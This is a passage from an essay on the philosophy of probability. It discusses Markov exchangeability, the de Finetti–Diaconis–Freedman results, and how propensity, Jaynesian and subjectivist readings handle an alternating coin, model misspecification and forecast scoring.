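where HH is the number of times heads follows heads, and so on. The average is over a distribution for a and b together, which, as *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) explains, acts as a prior on the unknown table.

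The proof reduces the problem to ordinary exchangeability. If the sequence is cut just before each return to the starting result, HHTHTTH… becomes the blocks H, HT, HTT and so on. Rearranging complete blocks doesn't change how many transitions of each kind there are, so the blocks are exchangeable, and de Finetti's original theorem applies to them.

Without the returns, the theorem can fail. *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) gives the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. No other sequence with the same start has the same transitions, so the symmetry condition holds trivially. But a Markov chain that repeats a number with probability q moves on with probability 1−q, so it repeats the number exactly once with probability q(1−q). This is at most 1/4, and averaging over chains cannot raise it to 1.

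*A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) gives a version of this result for finite sequences. It shows that a stretch of consecutive results from a longer finite sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains if the probabilities do not depend on where the stretch begins.

With independent uniform priors on a and b, Ann can apply the rule of succession to each row of the table. Nine of the 20 alternating tosses follow tails, and all nine are heads, so she gives heads a probability of 10/11, or 0.909, on toss 21, which also follows tails. The record is about 17,600 times more probable under this model than under the uniform prior on a single p. The ratio for the switching hypothesis is higher, at 97,000, because that hypothesis uses one number for both kinds of switch and so makes a narrower prediction.

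However, a uniform prior on a and b gives zero probability to a and b being equal, so Ann would be certain from the start that the last toss matters at least a little. Schwarz therefore recommends treating the ordinary coin as a separate hypothesis with its own weight.

Ann's predictions from the table also need not approach the overall proportion of heads. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that they always should if that proportion approaches a limit. Huttegger argues that this is wrong when results persistently depend on one another. For example, the alternating coin's proportion of heads approaches one half, but a sensible forecast of heads should approach 1 after tails and 0 after heads.

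### What the table refers to

A propensity theorist can treat a and b as two chances, because the last result may be part of the conditions for the next toss. This happens with the same-side bias if the tosser always starts with the side that just landed up. In red or blue, the chance depends on the score, which cannot be known from the last colour, so a propensity theorist would not expect a table for the colours to be enough.

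De Finetti can translate the table into bets, as he did with p. The statement "a is probably near 0.1" means that Ann expects heads on about a tenth of the next 1,000 tosses that follow heads. Fortini and Petrone also give conditions under which a rule for predicting the next result produces Markov exchangeable opinions, so Ann can start from her predictions without mentioning a table.

On Jaynes's reading, the pair of numbers labels hypotheses about the setup, such as "the tosser turns the coin over before each toss". Porta Mana and colleagues' conditions need a small change, because even someone who knew the right hypothesis could predict the next toss better by knowing how the last one landed. The conditions now have to require only that earlier tosses add nothing to the prediction once the hypothesis and the last result are known.

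Jaynes made a similar adjustment in chapter 3 of *Probability Theory*, for an urn that is not shaken thoroughly after each ball is put back. Drawing a red ball then makes red slightly more probable on the next draw, while earlier draws have a negligible effect. He even let readers call this a small "propensity", because it was a physical influence that worked only forwards in time.

The theorem for Markov chains therefore gives no reason to prefer one reading. All three also require a reason to consider only the last toss rather than the last two or three. A propensity theorist or a follower of Jaynes would look for that reason in the setup. De Finetti leaves the choice to Ann's judgement, which may rest on the same facts.

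### Should orderly sequences be more probable?

Schwarz doubts that rational opinions have any of these symmetries. He compares 20 alternating tosses with the sequence THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also has ten heads. He thinks the next toss after the alternating sequence will probably be heads, but has no such expectation after the other. He argues that someone with no further information should take seriously the possibilities that the coin has a stable chance of heads, that the tosses follow a fixed pattern, and that each toss depends on the one before, and that a mixture of all these has no useful symmetry.

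Markov exchangeability handles the alternating sequence but not every simple pattern. Suppose the block HHT occurs seven times, followed by one more head. If the pattern continues, the next toss will be heads. But of the 14 earlier tosses that followed heads, seven were heads and seven were tails, so the table with uniform priors gives heads a probability of 8/16, or one half. Ann could fix this by keeping a separate count for each possible pair of preceding results, but that method would still fail on some longer patterns.

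Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, suggests that an ideal reasoner might use Ray Solomonoff's "universal prior", which gives higher probability to sequences that short computer programs can generate. Under this prior, two sequences of the same length almost never have the same probability. The prior is uncomputable, so nobody can use it exactly.

Schwarz therefore defends exchangeability as a shortcut for people with limited memories. Fifty tosses have 1,125,899,906,842,624 possible sequences, and nobody could store and update a separate probability for each. A beta distribution over p needs only two numbers. He conjectures that the brain stores its opinions in roughly this form, and that doing so creates the illusion that chances are real.

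This is a plausible explanation of why people reason as if coins had chances, but it doesn't justify strict exchangeability. Ann could also count the switches, which takes very little extra memory and protects her against the alternating coin. The shortcut predicts well only where knowing the order wouldn't improve the predictions.

### Finding out that a model was wrong

If Ann's opinions are strictly exchangeable, she cannot detect a problem from the low probability of the alternating record alone, because all 184,756 arrangements of ten heads and ten tails are equally probable for her, including Schwarz's disorderly sequence. She has to check some feature of the record, such as the number of switches between heads and tails. The average over all the arrangements is 10 switches. Schwarz's disorderly sequence has 12, while the alternating record is one of only two arrangements with 19. Given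 ten heads and ten tails, exchangeability therefore makes the probability of 19 switches 1 in 92,378, whatever her prior over p.

This check doesn't require a probability for any rival hypothesis. But Ann must have had some reason to count switches, because if she chose a feature after seeing the results, she could make almost any sequence look extraordinary. She also needs another model, such as the table, to work out what to believe next.

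A propensity theorist would say that Ann's conjecture about the coin was false before anyone tossed it. The evidence against it is strong but not conclusive, because a fair coin could alternate 20 times by chance. To reject the conjecture, she has to decide that some results are too improbable to accept. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, combines this part of Popper's philosophy with de Finetti's exchangeability, so one can test a model against the world without believing in propensities.

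De Finetti recognised no true chance for Ann to be mistaken about, but he could still say that she had forecast badly. In his lecture *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, Dawid (2018) stresses that "subjective" does not mean "anything goes", and that a person's description of the world should aim to be a good one. De Finetti had his students give probabilities for Italian football results, and according to Gillies, the most successful forecaster was nearly always the porter, who knew more about football. By the same standard, Ann's total penalty of 5.64 compares badly with the 0.85 she would have received if she had relied on the switching hypothesis from the start. These penalties show how well the two sets of forecasts did on 20 tosses. De Finetti would regard it as a further matter of opinion whether the same forecasts would do well on the next 20.

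Schwarz proposes a version of de Finetti's view in which Ann can also say that she was wrong about the chance. He treats statements about chance as expressing symmetries in a person's opinions, and he allows that some priors are objectively better than others. If two scientists see the same data, and one thinks radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds while the other still says 42 years, Schwarz can call the second scientist's prior irrational. This version fits ordinary scientific language better, but it gives up a central part of de Finetti's position, that a person's opinions need only be coherent.

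On Jaynes's reading, Ann reasoned correctly from the hypotheses she had, but the right one was missing. She could not have learned this from the posterior, because Bayes's theorem only compares the hypotheses it is given. After 20 alternating tosses, the posterior is Beta(11, 11), an ordinary-looking distribution centred on one half. In chapter 4 of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes protects his robot by including the hypothesis that a machine has gone badly wrong, with a prior probability of one in a million. If Ann gave switching the same prior probability, 20 alternating tosses would raise it to about 0.09, and 30 would make the odds 80 to 1 in its favour.

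But she has to think of the switching hypothesis first. The hypothesis "something I haven't thought of is going on" does not give the alternating record any particular probability, so she cannot use Bayes's theorem to calculate how far the record supports it.
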